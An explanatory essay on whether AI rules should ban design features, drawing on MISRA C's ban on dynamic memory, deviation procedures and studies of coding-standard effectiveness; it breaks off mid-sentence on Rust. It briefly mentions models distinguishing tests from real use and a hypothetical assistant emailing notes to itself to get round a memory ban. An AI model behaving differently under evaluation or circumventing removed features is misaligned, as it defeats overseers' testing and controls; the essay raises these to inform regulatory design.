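# Should AI rules ban specific design features, as coding standards ban risky constructs?

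## What it means to ban a construct

A coding standard is a set of rules about how programmers may write software. Makers of cars, aircraft and spacecraft use them because a fault in their programs can kill people. Many of the rules concern single features of a programming language. For example, one rule might forbid a program to request memory while it is running, while another might require that a program never run out of memory. Both are meant to prevent a controller from stopping because it has no room left for its data, but engineers would comply with them in different ways, and inspectors would look for different things.

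People who write rules for advanced AI face a similar choice. They can limit design features, such as what a system remembers or which tools it can use, or they can require a level of safety and let developers decide how to reach it.

### Three kinds of rule

A running program keeps its data in the computer's working memory. It can reserve all the space it needs at the start, or it can request blocks as it needs them and return them afterwards, which programmers call dynamic memory allocation. In C, the functions malloc and free do this. Dynamic allocation can go wrong in several well-known ways. A program may fail to return blocks until no memory is left, or keep using a block it has already returned. Free space may also become scattered, so that a request for 20 kilobytes fails even though 40 are free, because they lie in four separate gaps of 10. Finding a gap also takes a varying amount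 of time, which matters in a brake controller that must respond within milliseconds.

A construct is an identifiable element of a program or design, and a construct ban forbids or limits its use regardless of the result in a given case. For example, Holzmann (2006), in *The Power of 10*, proposed ten rules for safety-critical code at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the third of which forbids dynamic memory allocation after startup. A call to malloc after startup violates this rule even if it would never have caused trouble.

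An outcome-based rule, such as "never run out of memory", sets a result or a tested level of safety and leaves the design open. To be sure a program will never run out of memory, someone has to know how much it will need under every sequence of inputs it might receive.

A program can break either rule without breaking the other. One that requests a hundred bytes every hour and always returns them breaks the ban but may never run out of memory. A program with no call to malloc can still run out, because each function in progress takes up space in a separate region, the stack, and a function that keeps calling itself (recursion) can fill it. Holzmann therefore bans recursion as well. With both constructs gone, a tool can work out an upper limit on memory use before the program runs. He also bans function pointers, which let a program decide during the run which function to call. They use hardly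 any memory, but he bans them partly because they can make it impossible for a tool to prove that there is no recursion.

A third option is to regulate the engineers' work. A process-based rule requires planning, analysis, records or review, but prescribes neither the design nor the result. For memory, it might require a written analysis of every way allocation could fail.

Real standards mix all of these. AUTOSAR's *Guidelines for the use of the C++14 language* (2018), written by a partnership of carmakers and their suppliers, contain all three within a few pages. One rule forbids malloc, free and two related functions. Another requires, among other results, that the project's memory functions avoid running out of memory. The next requires an analysis of how those functions could fail. AUTOSAR also labels each rule by how far a tool can check it. The ban is labelled "automated", the required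 result "partially automated" and the analysis "non-automated". The ban still allows engineers to write their own versions of malloc and free, provided that these have a known worst-case running time and draw on memory set aside at start-up.

A newer rule from MISRA, a family of coding standards that began in the car industry, is softer still. According to MathWorks' *MISRA C++:2023 Rule 21.6.1*, dynamic memory "should not be used", but few programs can avoid it completely. Under the rule, a project that breaks this ban by using dynamic memory has a process-based duty to justify the choice and record how it manages the problems.

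Scholars of regulation make much the same distinctions under other names. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by whether they intervene at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* starts from the distinction between means and ends, and warns that the everyday labels are used inconsistently. Officials use "performance-based", for example, both for rules that set a measurable result and for rules that require a safety management programme.

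Rules that set ends can also be hard to distinguish from rules that set means. The Mercatus Center, a US research centre, cites a court's remark that a rule requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark differs little from a rule requiring cars to have lights. That is true as long as lights are the only practical way to see in the dark. The UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* reports that pure versions of either approach are rare, since regulators tend to add guidance to goals and exceptions to prescriptive rules.

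### Why ban a means instead of a harm?

One reason to ban a design feature, rather than only the harm it could cause, is that some harms are rare or cannot be undone, so a rule that applies only after the event comes too late. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 LessWrong forum post, makes this point about proposals to outlaw artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Some of these proposals define what they forbid as anything that could lead to human extinction. Nobody would be left to enforce such a law by the time a breach could be proved. The post recommends the approach of nuclear agreements, which use measurable quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or a missile's ability to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres.

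This is a good argument against rules that wait for the final harm, but it doesn't fully justify banning constructs. An outcome-based rule can apply early if it sets a test, such as requiring a builder to show that everyone can leave a building within a given time. The post's own examples of AI thresholds, such as the ability to replicate without human help, are capabilities that a tester would measure, not design features. The argument against relying on penalties after the fact is stronger. According to the National Academies, firms may underestimate their liability because they don't expect an accident or because bankruptcy caps what they can lose, and such penalties may be unacceptable as the only control when the harm could be catastrophic.

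Testing also has limits. Holzmann notes that ten switches that include or leave out parts of a program when it is built can produce 1,024 (2^10) versions, each needing its own tests, so he wants very few such switches. With AI, the number of cases to test has no obvious limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. It adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed. Checking whether a model obeys a limit on design does not depend on how it behaves in tests, at least if someone can inspect the design.

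A construct is also sometimes easier to see than its effects. Rules about results work only where a regulator can measure the results at a tolerable cost. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of American meat inspectors, who long judged carcasses by sight and smell and so could not reliably detect microbes.

Coglianese and Lazer's conclusion, however, is awkward for anyone who wants to ban AI constructs. They think prescribing the means suits an industry whose firms work alike and whose technology stays much the same. Where results are hard to measure and the technology varies or keeps changing, they favour process-based rules, because the firms know more than the regulator about how to control the danger. Frontier AI looks a lot like the second situation. But under process-based rules, a firm may write a plan and then ignore it. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that required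 users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less of them, but did not require them to carry out the plan.

### What a ban costs

A construct ban forbids harmless uses along with harmful ones, so it rules out even the program that requests its hundred bytes and always returns them. Holzmann accepts that his rules might strike some people as "draconian" but thinks the extra effort is worthwhile for critical code, because engineers can then show more convincingly that the code will work. A ban can also miss dangers that arise in other ways, such as the full stack. Coglianese and Lazer add a drawback that grows over time, which is that a firm that must use a particular method has little reason to look for a better one.

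Programmers can also replace a banned construct with a substitute that may carry the same risk. A programmer barred from calling malloc can reserve one large block of memory at the start and write a private routine that hands out pieces of it. This is the remedy AUTOSAR intends, provided the routine is well written. A careless routine can fragment the free space just as before, and a tool that searches for the word "malloc" will not detect the problem. The LessWrong post predicts similar workarounds if lawmakers settle for a crude measure, such as a cap on the computing power used to train AI. It expects AI companies' lawyers to look for ways around the rule, much as multinationals arrange their taxes to stay just inside the law.

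A substitute for a banned construct may be safer, or it may be the same construct under another name, and the text of the ban rarely determines which.

### Where the features of an AI system sit

The AI proposals concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models rather than writing them line by line. They build a network of simple calculating units and train it on huge amounts of data. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. These strengths, called weights, are the numbers that determine how the model responds. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, but the text the model works from keeps changing. The model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once.

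A model alone only takes in and produces text, images or sound. To let it carry out tasks, developers surround it with a scaffold, which is ordinary software that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. A tool here is any function the scaffold runs when the model calls it, such as a web search or a payment. An agent is a model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again.

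Suppose a company offers an assistant that books travel, and a customer types that she must be in Lisbon by noon on Tuesday. The scaffold assembles a text from the company's standing instructions, a list of tools, notes about the customer, and her message. The model processes this text and writes a request to search for flights. The model has no connection to any airline, so the scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then processes the longer text and picks the next step. A few rounds later, the model requests a payment, and the scaffold charges her card.

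The notes about the customer are persistent memory, information that a system stores in one session and can use in a later one. They might be no more than a file with the line "aisle seat, no early departures". Without the file, the same model with the same weights has no information about her next month. (This is a different thing from the working memory that malloc hands out, although the word is the same.)

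The design includes self-modification if the assistant can change its own weights, code or standing instructions. In a mild form, the assistant would be allowed to add a line to the instructions it follows for all customers, saying which booking site to try first. In a stronger form, it would rewrite parts of the scaffold. The company might also use online learning, updating the weights from each day's bookings while the assistant is in service.

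A flight search with fixed fields for city and date is a narrow tool, while a web browser, or a command line where the assistant can run any program it writes, is open-ended. Nobody can list in advance everything the assistant might do with an open-ended tool.

Most of these features, including the notes, standing instructions and tools, are in the scaffold, in files and code that a person can read. Online learning and latent reasoning are exceptions. Online learning changes the model's weights. Latent reasoning is when a model works through several steps in its internal numbers without writing them out, as it often does in its chain of thought. This happens inside the network, so an inspector can't point to a line of code that does it.

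Where a feature is located also affects who has to obey the rule. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other components, and the two may come from different companies. A rule that applied only to the model's developer would not cover a memory file that a travel firm added later. Scaffolds are also easy to alter. If the travel firm removed the file but still let the assistant send and read email, the assistant could email the notes to its own account and look them up next time.

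### Four questions

Whether a ban is worth having turns on four questions, and they apply to an engine controller as much as to a booking assistant.

Some features are easier than others to define so that two inspectors will agree on whether a system has them. A call to malloc is easy to define, but persistent memory is harder. If an assistant can look up a customer's past trips in an airline's database, one inspector might count that as memory and another might call it a tool.

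Enforcing a ban on a design feature requires checking that the feature is absent. Holzmann complained that tools could not thoroughly check most coding guidelines, and that the guidelines had little effect on what programmers wrote. Checking for a banned feature is easier in a scaffold, which is code, than in weights, which are a very long list of numbers.

Does removing the feature reduce harm? Evidence that programmers have stopped using a construct is not yet evidence of fewer accidents.

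The effect of a ban depends on what is lost and what replaces it. Without stored notes, the customer might just type her preferences again. Or the travel firm might load her whole email archive into the context window at the start of each session, which would give the model far more private information about her than one line about aisle seats.

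## How MISRA C bans dynamic memory

MISRA C is a set of guidelines for writing safety-critical programs in C, where programmers manage dynamic memory with functions such as malloc and free. Manufacturers, component suppliers and engineering consultancies write it together. The first edition, in 1998, merged private rulebooks from Ford and Land Rover (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines*, 2021). Engineers have since adopted it in rail, aerospace, military and medical work, according to MISRA's own history. The current edition, MISRA C:2025, dates from March 2025 (Perforce, *What Developers Need to Know About MISRA C:2025*, 2025) and contains 223 guidelines (AbsInt, *Astrée and RuleChecker release 25.04*).

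### What can go wrong

In C, malloc returns a pointer, which holds the address of a new block of memory. The program has to keep this pointer and pass it to free when it no longer needs the block. A program can leak memory by never freeing a block, use a block after freeing it, or free the same block twice. Freeing a block twice can damage the list that malloc uses to track free space, and two later requests may then receive the same block. The C standard does not define what happens after a block is freed twice or used after being freed. The program might crash at once or run for weeks on corrupted data.

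Bagnara and colleagues, two of whom sit on MISRA's working groups, describe ways to avoid these mistakes. The mistakes can't happen if the computer has enough memory that the program never needs to free any. A garbage collector, which automatically finds and frees unused blocks, also prevents them but makes the program's running time harder to predict.

Fragmentation and uneven timing are harder to prevent, because they can affect even a program that frees every block correctly. Fragmentation is a particular problem in devices that run for weeks, and often makes it very hard to prove that memory will never run out. Bagnara and colleagues put the ban on dynamic memory in a group of 28 guidelines labelled "hard to do right", which cover features that may be very useful but take considerable expertise to use in a critical system.

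### A message buffer, written twice

Suppose a controller in a car receives messages from a distance sensor. The messages vary in length, so the engineer's first version of the code requests a block of memory to fit each one.

```c
void on_message(const uint8_t *data, size_t length)
{
    uint8_t *copy = malloc(length);     /* request a block */
    if (copy == NULL) {
        return;                         /* no memory left: drop message */
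    }
    (void)memcpy(copy, data, length);   /* copy the message into it */
    if (!checksum_ok(copy, length)) {
        return;                         /* damaged message: drop it */
    }
    process(copy, length);
    free(copy);                         /* give the block back */
}
```

This works for every intact message. But when electrical interference damages one, the function stops at the second "return" and never reaches free. If the messages are 64 bytes long, one arrives damaged every second, and the controller has 64 kilobytes for such blocks, the memory runs out after about 17 minutes. From then on the program drops every message from the sensor. A test with a clean signal would not reveal the fault, however long it ran.

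The second version reserves a buffer of fixed size before the program starts.

```c
#define MAX_LENGTH 64U

void on_message(const uint8_t *data, size_t length)
{
    static uint8_t copy[MAX_LENGTH];    /* reserved in advance */
    if (length > MAX_LENGTH) {
        count_rejected();
    } else {
        (void)memcpy(copy, data, length);
        if (checksum_ok(copy, length)) {
            process(copy, length);
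        }
    }
}
```

A damaged message can no longer leak memory, because the program never has to free a buffer. No message waits while malloc searches for a free block. If the reserved buffers together exceed the chip's memory, the program normally fails to build, so the engineer finds the problem before the device is in use.

But she has to choose a maximum message length, and if the carmaker later fits a sensor that sends 80-byte messages, the program will reject all of them until someone raises the limit and rebuilds the program. Fixed buffers can also waste memory. A queue with room for 20 messages always occupies 1,280 bytes, even if most messages are 8 bytes long and 160 bytes would usually be enough.

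The rewrite also adds a new risk. If she forgets to check the length, a long message will overwrite whatever is next to the buffer, whereas the block from malloc was always big enough. The process function can still make the mistake of keeping the buffer's address and reading from it later. In the first version, this would have been a use after release, but in the rewrite the function will read the next message instead.

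### What the current edition forbids

The manual for CodeSonar, a checking tool from AdaCore, lists every guideline in MISRA C:2025 with its status. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Guideline | Requirement | Category | Decidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 4.12 | No dynamic memory allocation | Required | No |
| Rule 21.3 | No use of the standard library's allocation functions, such as malloc and free | Required | Yes |
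| Rule 22.1 | Release everything obtained dynamically from the standard library | Required | No |
| Rule 22.2 | Free only blocks that came from the standard library | Mandatory | No |
| Rule 17.2 | No recursion | Required | No |
| Rule 15.1 | Avoid goto | Advisory | Yes |
| Rules 15.2 and 15.3 | Any goto must jump forward in the same function, to a label in the same block or one around it | Required | Yes |
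| Rule 9.1 | Never read a local variable before giving it a value | Mandatory | No |

A guideline's category determines whether and how a project may break it. A project may never break a mandatory guideline. It may break a required one only with a deviation, a documented and approved exception. It should follow an advisory guideline as far as is reasonably practical. It must identify any violations of advisory guidelines but doesn't need formal approval for them.

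Only 22 of the 223 guidelines in AdaCore's list are mandatory. Most of those forbid outright mistakes, such as freeing a block that malloc never supplied, which no sound program needs to do. The bans on dynamic memory and recursion are classed as required rather than mandatory, because a sound program might have a good reason to use either.

MISRA C is less strict about goto, which makes a program jump to a labelled line. It discourages goto, but programmers who use it anyway must keep to the forms that are easiest to follow.

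MISRA also drops some rules. Earlier editions advised giving each function a single exit, at its end. The 2025 edition lists this rule as "disapplied", which means that MISRA no longer requires compliance, according to the software company Qt. Qt adds that two broader safety standards, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, still encourage something similar. Yet a checker for that rule would have flagged both early returns in the first version of the message handler, including the one that caused the leak.

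A customer can make the guidelines stricter. Under *MISRA Compliance:2020* (MISRA, 2020), which sets out what a project must do to claim compliance, the customer and the supplier agree on a category for each guideline at the start. They may make a required guideline, such as the ban on dynamic memory, mandatory but not advisory. A carmaker could therefore refuse all exceptions to the ban.

### Why the ban appears twice

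MISRA C has two bans on dynamic memory because it has two kinds of guideline, rules and directives. MISRA defines a rule as a guideline that sets complete and objective requirements on the source code, so compliance depends on the code alone. Compliance with a directive also depends on other things, such as design documents or the way a team works, and may call for judgement.

Rule 21.3 forbids the standard library's memory allocation and deallocation functions by name, so a tool can search for them. But a programmer could comply with the rule and still allocate memory dynamically by writing a private version of malloc. Directive 4.12 forbids this too, because it covers dynamic memory allocation however a programmer implements it, as Bagnara and colleagues explain.

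The drawback of the ban is that someone has to decide what counts as dynamic allocation. Suppose the message handler took its buffer from a pool of 20 fixed slots of 64 bytes and returned it afterwards. The pool can't fragment, and finding a free slot takes a short, predictable time. But a programmer could forget to return a slot, and after 20 such mistakes the pool would be empty. Two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether this is dynamic allocation.

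### What a tool can decide

Checking 223 guidelines by eye would be slow and unreliable, so engineers rely mostly on static analysis, in which a tool examines a program's code without running it. A rule is decidable if a tool can always determine correctly whether any given code complies with it. AdaCore lists 150 of the 201 rules in MISRA C:2025 as decidable and the other 51 as undecidable.

MISRA illustrates the difference with the rule against reading a variable before it has a value. In its example, a function g creates a variable x without giving it a value, passes the address of x to a second function, f, and then returns the value of x. The code complies with the rule only if f stores a value at that address. Otherwise, g returns whatever was already in memory. A tool that examines g alone can only report a possible violation, and f may be in a different file.

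Even the code of f may not show whether it will store a value. For example, f might do so only if a sensor reading exceeds 10, or only after a long search ends. A result that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936 shows that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever finish. MISRA therefore warns that a rule is likely to be undecidable if compliance depends on a value at run time, or on whether the program reaches a certain line. The ban on recursion is undecidable because a program may use function pointers, which Holzmann forbids partly for that reason.

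The programmer can often remove the doubt. If g sets x to zero on the line that creates it, a tool can confirm from that line alone that x has a value, whatever f does. MISRA notes that conservative coding of this kind can make an undecidable rule checkable for particular code. Similarly, the length check in the second message handler lets a tool confirm that the copy will fit, without any information about the sensor.

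Conservative code keeps the program from reading leftover memory, but the program can still be wrong. If f was supposed to supply a value and failed to, g now returns zero, which may look like a real reading.

Testing is a poor substitute for such checks. Bagnara and colleagues describe a simplified version of a real bug in which a program sets a pointer only if a condition holds, which it usually does. Tests would probably miss the case where it doesn't, but an attacker who controlled the leftover contents of memory could use that case to make the program run a function of their choice.

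The strongest technical case for banning malloc rests on the same difference. "Release everything you obtain" is closer to what engineers want, but it is undecidable because it depends on the path a program takes, so a tool can only sometimes check it. "Do not call malloc" rules out some harmless programs, but it is decidable, so a tool can always check whether code complies.

### How to get an exception

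The ban is a required guideline, so a project can still use dynamic memory if it gets a deviation. MISRA gives a worked example about a different rule, in which a team writes software that affects a vehicle's exhaust emissions.

One guideline requires the team's engineers to convert two numbers explicitly to a larger size before multiplying them. The result is the same without the explicit conversion, but the compiler translates the explicit version into machine instructions that take the processor up to 100 cycles instead of one. The program might then miss a deadline of 10 microseconds, and the vehicle might miss its legal emissions target, at a cost of more than $10 million.

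Changing the code is the preferred remedy for any violation, so a team that wants to keep one must show that it has no reasonable alternative. MISRA does not accept the developer's convenience as a reason. In the example, the engineers consider a faster clock, but the processor can't run fast enough. A different processor would cost about $250,000 and delay the project. No other compiler is good enough, and the current compiler's maker will not support changes to its multiplication routine.

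Next, the team needs one of the four reasons MISRA accepts for a deviation. The deviation may improve another aspect of the code's quality, such as speed, as long as the code remains safe and secure. It may be necessary for direct access to the hardware. It may resolve a conflict that appears only when the team combines its code with code from elsewhere. Or the outside code may itself break the rule, in which case the team has to show that the violation does no harm.

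The team then writes a deviation record, which names the guideline, describes when breaking it is acceptable, gives the reason and technical background, and sets out any risk assessment and precautions. The record must also let a reviewer find every place where the code breaks the guideline. The example uses ten numbered tags for this purpose, and the engineers switch off the tool's warning only inside the multiplication.

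A deviation permit can save much of this work. It describes in general terms a situation in which breaking a guideline may be justified, sets conditions, and is approved in advance. The permit in the example covers only multiplications of exactly two 16-bit numbers. Customers and suppliers can write permits, and MISRA publishes some. MISRA says its permits for the 2012 edition help mainly with hardware access and automatically generated code. But a permit does not grant an exception by itself, and the project still needs a record and an approval.

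Finally, a designated technical authority has to consent. In the example, the software team leader raises the request on 14 March and the engineering director approves it on 12 April. The supplier delivers the records with the software, along with a summary that marks the guideline as "Deviations" instead of "Compliant".

A request to use dynamic memory would follow the same path. Suppose a controller counts the car's sensors at start-up, allocates memory for them, and never calls malloc again. Its engineers could argue that the start-up checks will show whether there is enough memory before the car moves. Bagnara and colleagues report that the coding standard for the Joint Strike Fighter, an American fighter aircraft, recommends this approach. Allocating memory while the car is being driven would be much harder to defend. The engineers would have to show that total memory use has an upper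 limit, that fragmentation can't exhaust the available memory, and that no allocation takes too long.

The weak point of this procedure is that the technical authority may work for the supplier. MISRA lets the supplier and customer settle in their contract whether the customer helps approve each deviation. In one arrangement it describes, the supplier writes its own deviations and the customer reviews them at milestones, which leaves a greater risk that the customer will later find some unreasonable. In another, the contract makes most guidelines mandatory and allows deviations from the rest only under permits agreed beforehand. The supplier can validly claim compliance under either arrangement, so a customer learns little from the claim without reading the records.

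### Code from elsewhere

Few projects write all their own software. They also use operating systems, device drivers, purchased libraries and code from older products, all of which MISRA calls adopted code. Much of it wasn't written to follow MISRA C, and the project often can't change it. Even when changes are possible, rewriting code with a good record may introduce new faults.

MISRA separates whether adopted code is safe enough from whether it follows the guidelines. It considers compliance neither necessary nor sufficient for quality. A project may apply a less strict plan to adopted code than to its own, for instance by allowing deviations from a guideline that its own programmers must always obey, but it still has to review every violation. Code that breaks one of MISRA's original mandatory guidelines can never count as compliant, wherever it came from.

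The code inside the C standard library does not have to follow the MISRA C guidelines, because it comes with the compiler and often relies on techniques they forbid. The project's own code is still not allowed to call malloc.

Combining code can also create violations that neither part had alone. For example, if a function in the project's code calls a purchased library that then calls the same function back, the combined program is recursive.

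### Why C++ relaxed the ban

MISRA also publishes guidelines for C++, a larger language that grew out of C. The first edition, in 2008, had a required rule worded almost the same as the C directive: "Dynamic heap memory allocation shall not be used" (MathWorks, *MISRA C++:2008 Rule 18-4-1*). The 2023 edition made the rule advisory. A 2026 correction adds no new guidelines, according to Qt's *MISRA C++:2023 (TC1:2026) Supported From Day One*.

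The best explanation of the change comes from AUTOSAR, whose own C++ guidelines had already relaxed the ban. It listed the complete ban on dynamic memory as one way the 2008 edition was "not complete / fully appropriate". It also cited better compilers and checking tools, and developers' strong need for powerful language features. Its guidelines were for high-end controllers with full operating systems rather than the smallest chips in a car. MISRA and AUTOSAR later combined their C++ standards into the 2023 edition, according to All About Industries' *Safety-critical software*.

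The ban also restricted programmers more in C++ than in C. In C, dynamic allocation usually happens when a programmer writes a call to malloc. In C++, ordinary parts of the standard library, such as lists that grow as a program adds items, can request memory without such a call. A programmer who obeyed the 2008 rule had to give up much of the library. In *The Misra C++:2023 Guidelines*, the summary of a conference talk, Kaiser calls the old rules "overly restrictive" for this reason and notes that the new edition allows the library's containers, such as these lists.

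C++ also has better protection against some of the mistakes. A programmer can attach a block to an object that frees the block when the program leaves the section of code that uses it. In the first message handler, such an object would have released the block at either early return. It would not have prevented fragmentation or made the timing of requests predictable, so AUTOSAR set conditions on both.

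The 2023 edition of MISRA C++ still has a rule against what it calls advanced memory management, in which programmers handle difficult details such as when an object's lifetime begins and ends, according to MathWorks' *MISRA C++:2023 Rule 21.6.3*. None of the reasons for relaxing the C++ rules shows that dynamic memory is harmless. Studies of real programs are needed to show whether such bans reduce faults.

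### What the ban depends on

A tool can only check for malloc if it can read the program, but some suppliers deliver libraries only as machine code to protect their trade secrets. MISRA suggests that the supplier issue a statement of compliance, that both companies run the same tools on their own source code, or that the customer analyse the machine code. Even so, the customer can't fully check guidelines that apply to the whole program, such as the ban on recursion.

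The ban also needs a precise definition of the language. C has an international standard that specifies what malloc and free do, so different tools can check for the same thing. Compilers often add functions, and each may offer another way to do what the ban forbids. For example, MathWorks designed its checker for the 2008 C++ rule to also flag a function called alloca, whose memory can't leak but can still run out. A tool also has to match the compiler in details such as the size of an integer, or its analysis of the code may be wrong.

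Finally, engineers need another way to do the job. A fixed buffer works for the distance sensor because engineers can find out how long its longest message is before the car is built. They can usually give up recursion too, because, as Bagnara and colleagues point out, it helps most with nested data, such as the text of a programming language, which critical systems seldom process. The C++ programmers had no easy replacement for half their library, and in their case the ban became advice.

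## Whether banning constructs reduced software faults

Carmakers have used MISRA C since 1998, but few researchers have measured whether it prevents faults. Hatton (2005), in *Language subsetting in an industrial context*, argued that requiring programmers to obey every rule could even increase the number of faults in their programs.

### Hatton's inequality

Hatton sorted coding rules by the evidence behind them. Some are matters of style, such as a rule that the names of local variables start with "L". Others, such as the ban on goto, might prevent failures, but nobody had measured whether they do. Measurements link violations of the rest directly to failures. A checker that applies only this last group to typical commercial C code finds about 8 faults per 1,000 lines. MISRA checkers produce far more warnings than that, and Hatton counted the excess as false alarms.

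A programmer who has to comply with the whole standard must change the code in response to every warning, including the false alarms, and any change can introduce a new fault. Suppose that, in every 1,000 lines, a standard flags f real faults and g harmless passages, and that each correction introduces a new fault with probability p. Correcting everything removes the f original faults but adds p new ones, on average, for each of the f + g corrections. The program ends up with more faults if

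fp + gp > f

which is the same as

f/g < p/(1 − p)

Complying with a coding standard adds more faults than it removes when a correction is more likely to introduce a fault than the warning is to point to a real one.

Hatton assumed a 15% chance that a code change introduces a new fault, a figure he took from Adams's study of repairs to IBM software in the 1980s. At that rate, a standard that catches 8 real faults can flag about 45 harmless passages before compliance does more harm than good. Hatton estimated that the 1998 edition of MISRA C caught about one real fault for every 50 false alarms. He then ran checks for the 1998 and 2004 editions on seven commercial packages with about 135,000 lines in total, including an engine management system and a racing car controller. The 2004 edition produced 29% fewer false alarms, which improved the ratio only to about one real fault for every 35 false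 alarms.

| Per 1,000 lines of code | 1998 edition | 2004 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults flagged (f) | 8 | 8 |
| Harmless passages flagged (g) | about 400 | about 280 |
| Faults after full compliance, if p = 0.15 | about 61 | about 43 |
| Compliance reduces faults only if p is below | about 2.0% | about 2.8% |

Some of the false alarms were hard to defend. The 2004 edition, for example, prohibited storing 1.5 in one of C's smaller decimal types because C treats 1.5 as a value of a larger type and has to convert it, even though the conversion is safe. Hatton concluded that neither edition was suitable for use without carefully chosen exceptions.

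### Does a correction really go wrong 15% of the time?

The inequality is correct, but the numbers Hatton put into it are uncertain. He took the figure of 8 from earlier studies of other code, assumed that MISRA's rules would catch all 8, and treated everything else as harmless, without inspecting individual warnings to see which were real. Assuming that the rules would catch all 8 favours MISRA, since they may miss some real faults. But he also counted a warning as false whenever nobody had yet measured a link between its rule and failures, which is unfair to rules that work but haven't been studied.

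The figure of 0.15 is also doubtful. Adams studied repairs to products that customers were already using. Such a repair requires an engineer to work out why a program failed and change what it does. Many MISRA corrections are much simpler. The rules that Hatton found to produce the most false alarms include ones that require braces around the body of every loop and parentheses in expressions that mix several operators. An engineer can add these without changing the program's behaviour, and can often confirm this by checking that the compiler produces the same machine code as before.

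Other corrections are riskier. Hatton's list also includes rules on converting between integer types, and the rule that each function must have a single exit, which can mean restructuring the whole function. If four-fifths of the 288 corrections under the 2004 edition were trivial and went wrong once in a thousand times, while the rest went wrong as often as Adams's repairs, full compliance would leave about 9 faults per 1,000 lines instead of 8. That is a small net increase, and nearly all of the new faults would come from the riskier corrections.

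A more basic reply to Hatton is that code written to the standard from the start needs no corrections to comply with it. A programmer who knows the rule about braces types them as she writes the loop, so p doesn't apply. The standard then reduces faults only if she makes fewer mistakes when she writes in the permitted way. Sometimes she might make more, for example by forgetting the length check that a fixed buffer needs. Hatton's figures can't settle this. His argument is strongest for older code that a company has to bring into compliance.

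### Tracking violations in a video driver

Hatton had to estimate the share of warnings that point to real faults. Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, measured that share for each rule in a real project. NXP, a chipmaker, gave them the full history of a driver with about 91,000 lines of C, written for a small card that let phones receive television. The driver's programmers had not followed any coding standard, so they had not removed the violations that the researchers wanted to count.

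Boogerd and Moonen ran a MISRA C:2004 checker on 214 versions of the driver from August 2006 to June 2007 and followed each flagged line from version to version. They counted a line as a hit if a programmer later changed or deleted it to repair a reported fault, and as a false alarm if it changed for some other reason or was still there at the end.

A rule's warnings can be right by chance. Over the project's history, programmers changed or deleted 17% of all lines while fixing faults, so picking lines at random would be right 17% of the time. A rule whose warnings are right 10% of the time would be worse than picking at random.

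The driver broke 72 of the standard's 141 rules. In Boogerd and Moonen's test, only 9 of those 72 were significantly better than chance at locating faulty lines, and 29 located none. If corrections went wrong as often as Adams found, 61 of the 72 rules would not be worth enforcing. Boogerd and Moonen concluded that obeying the whole standard might have made the driver less reliable.

Four of the nine successful rules had only two violations each, one of which was a hit. Two lines picked at random would include at least one repaired line 31% of the time, so these four rules could easily have succeeded by chance. Of the 29 rules with no hits, 16 had fewer than ten violations each, and some of those may have had no hits by chance.

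The ban on dynamic memory, rule 20.4 in that edition, was one of the 29. Checkers flagged 44 violations of it, and none was a hit. This is very unlikely to be chance, since 44 random lines would all miss only about once in 3,600 tries. But Boogerd and Moonen acknowledge that the method can miss faults that programmers fix by adding new lines, and many memory leaks are fixed this way. To fix the leak in the sensor's message handler, an engineer would add a call to free before the second return and leave the malloc line unchanged, so the method would count the violation as a false alarm.

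The study also counted only faults that someone had found and reported. If the rule flagged a fault that testing tends to miss, and that fault was still in the driver when the project ended, the study did not count it in the rule's favor.

In *OpenSSL Bug*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2014) criticised one of the study's statistical techniques but thought a better one would not change the overall results. He traced bad rules to the way committees write them. A volunteer who has lost a week to a bug may propose a rule against it, even if the bug is rare or the alternatives are worse. Even so, he considered MISRA C the best public guideline available, though he thought having no guideline was better than using any of the others.

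### A second project gave different rules

A single driver can't show how the rules perform elsewhere, so Boogerd and Moonen repeated the work on a component of NXP's television software and published the results in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (2009). Most of this code was mature and didn't change during the project. Any rule would therefore have looked good if its violations were in the newer files, where programmers were making all the repairs. To account for this, the researchers also tested whether each rule did better than chance within the changed files alone, which eliminated 18 rules that had seemed to work.

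The component broke 88 rules, of which ten remained. Only one of these ten, a rule about declaring functions before use, had also succeeded in the driver, although the two projects came from the same company. The ban on dynamic memory had 100 violations and again no hits, though only 23 of the violations were in files that changed.

This time, Boogerd and Moonen measured how often newly written lines in the component turned out to be faulty, instead of relying on Adams for the chance that a change goes wrong. Only the same 10 rules did significantly better than that rate. Even if correcting a violation is safer than making an average change, they pointed out, about half the rules had no hits at all.

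The follow-up also weakens part of Hatton's case. He had named the rule on converting between integer types as the biggest source of false alarms in the 2004 edition, but in the television component it was one of the ten successful rules. An architect on the project independently suspected that such conversions were linked to known faults, and his team was already correcting them. A rule can produce many warnings because programmers often make the mistake it forbids.

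Boogerd and Moonen recommend that a long-running project start with a few rules suited to its field, then add others that prove good at predicting faults. This advice is sensible, but it requires many faults to learn from. A manufacturer of brake controllers can't wait for enough failures to find out which rules would have prevented them.

The two studies show that most violations of MISRA C were poor predictors of the faults programmers fixed, which is a good reason not to enforce every rule on old code. But neither study compared projects that followed MISRA C with similar projects that did not, so they don't show how many faults a programmer avoids by never calling a banned function such as malloc.

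### A ban built into the language

A programming language can also ban a construct by design. Rust, which is used for the same kinds of work as C and C++, does this for the most dangerous memory errors. It allows dynamic memory allocation, but its compiler normally rejects a program unless it can verify that the program will not use a block of memory after freeing it or free the same block twice.

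Each block in Rust has an owner, and the program frees the block when its owner goes out of use. A programmer can also transfer a block to a new owner, as in this fragment:

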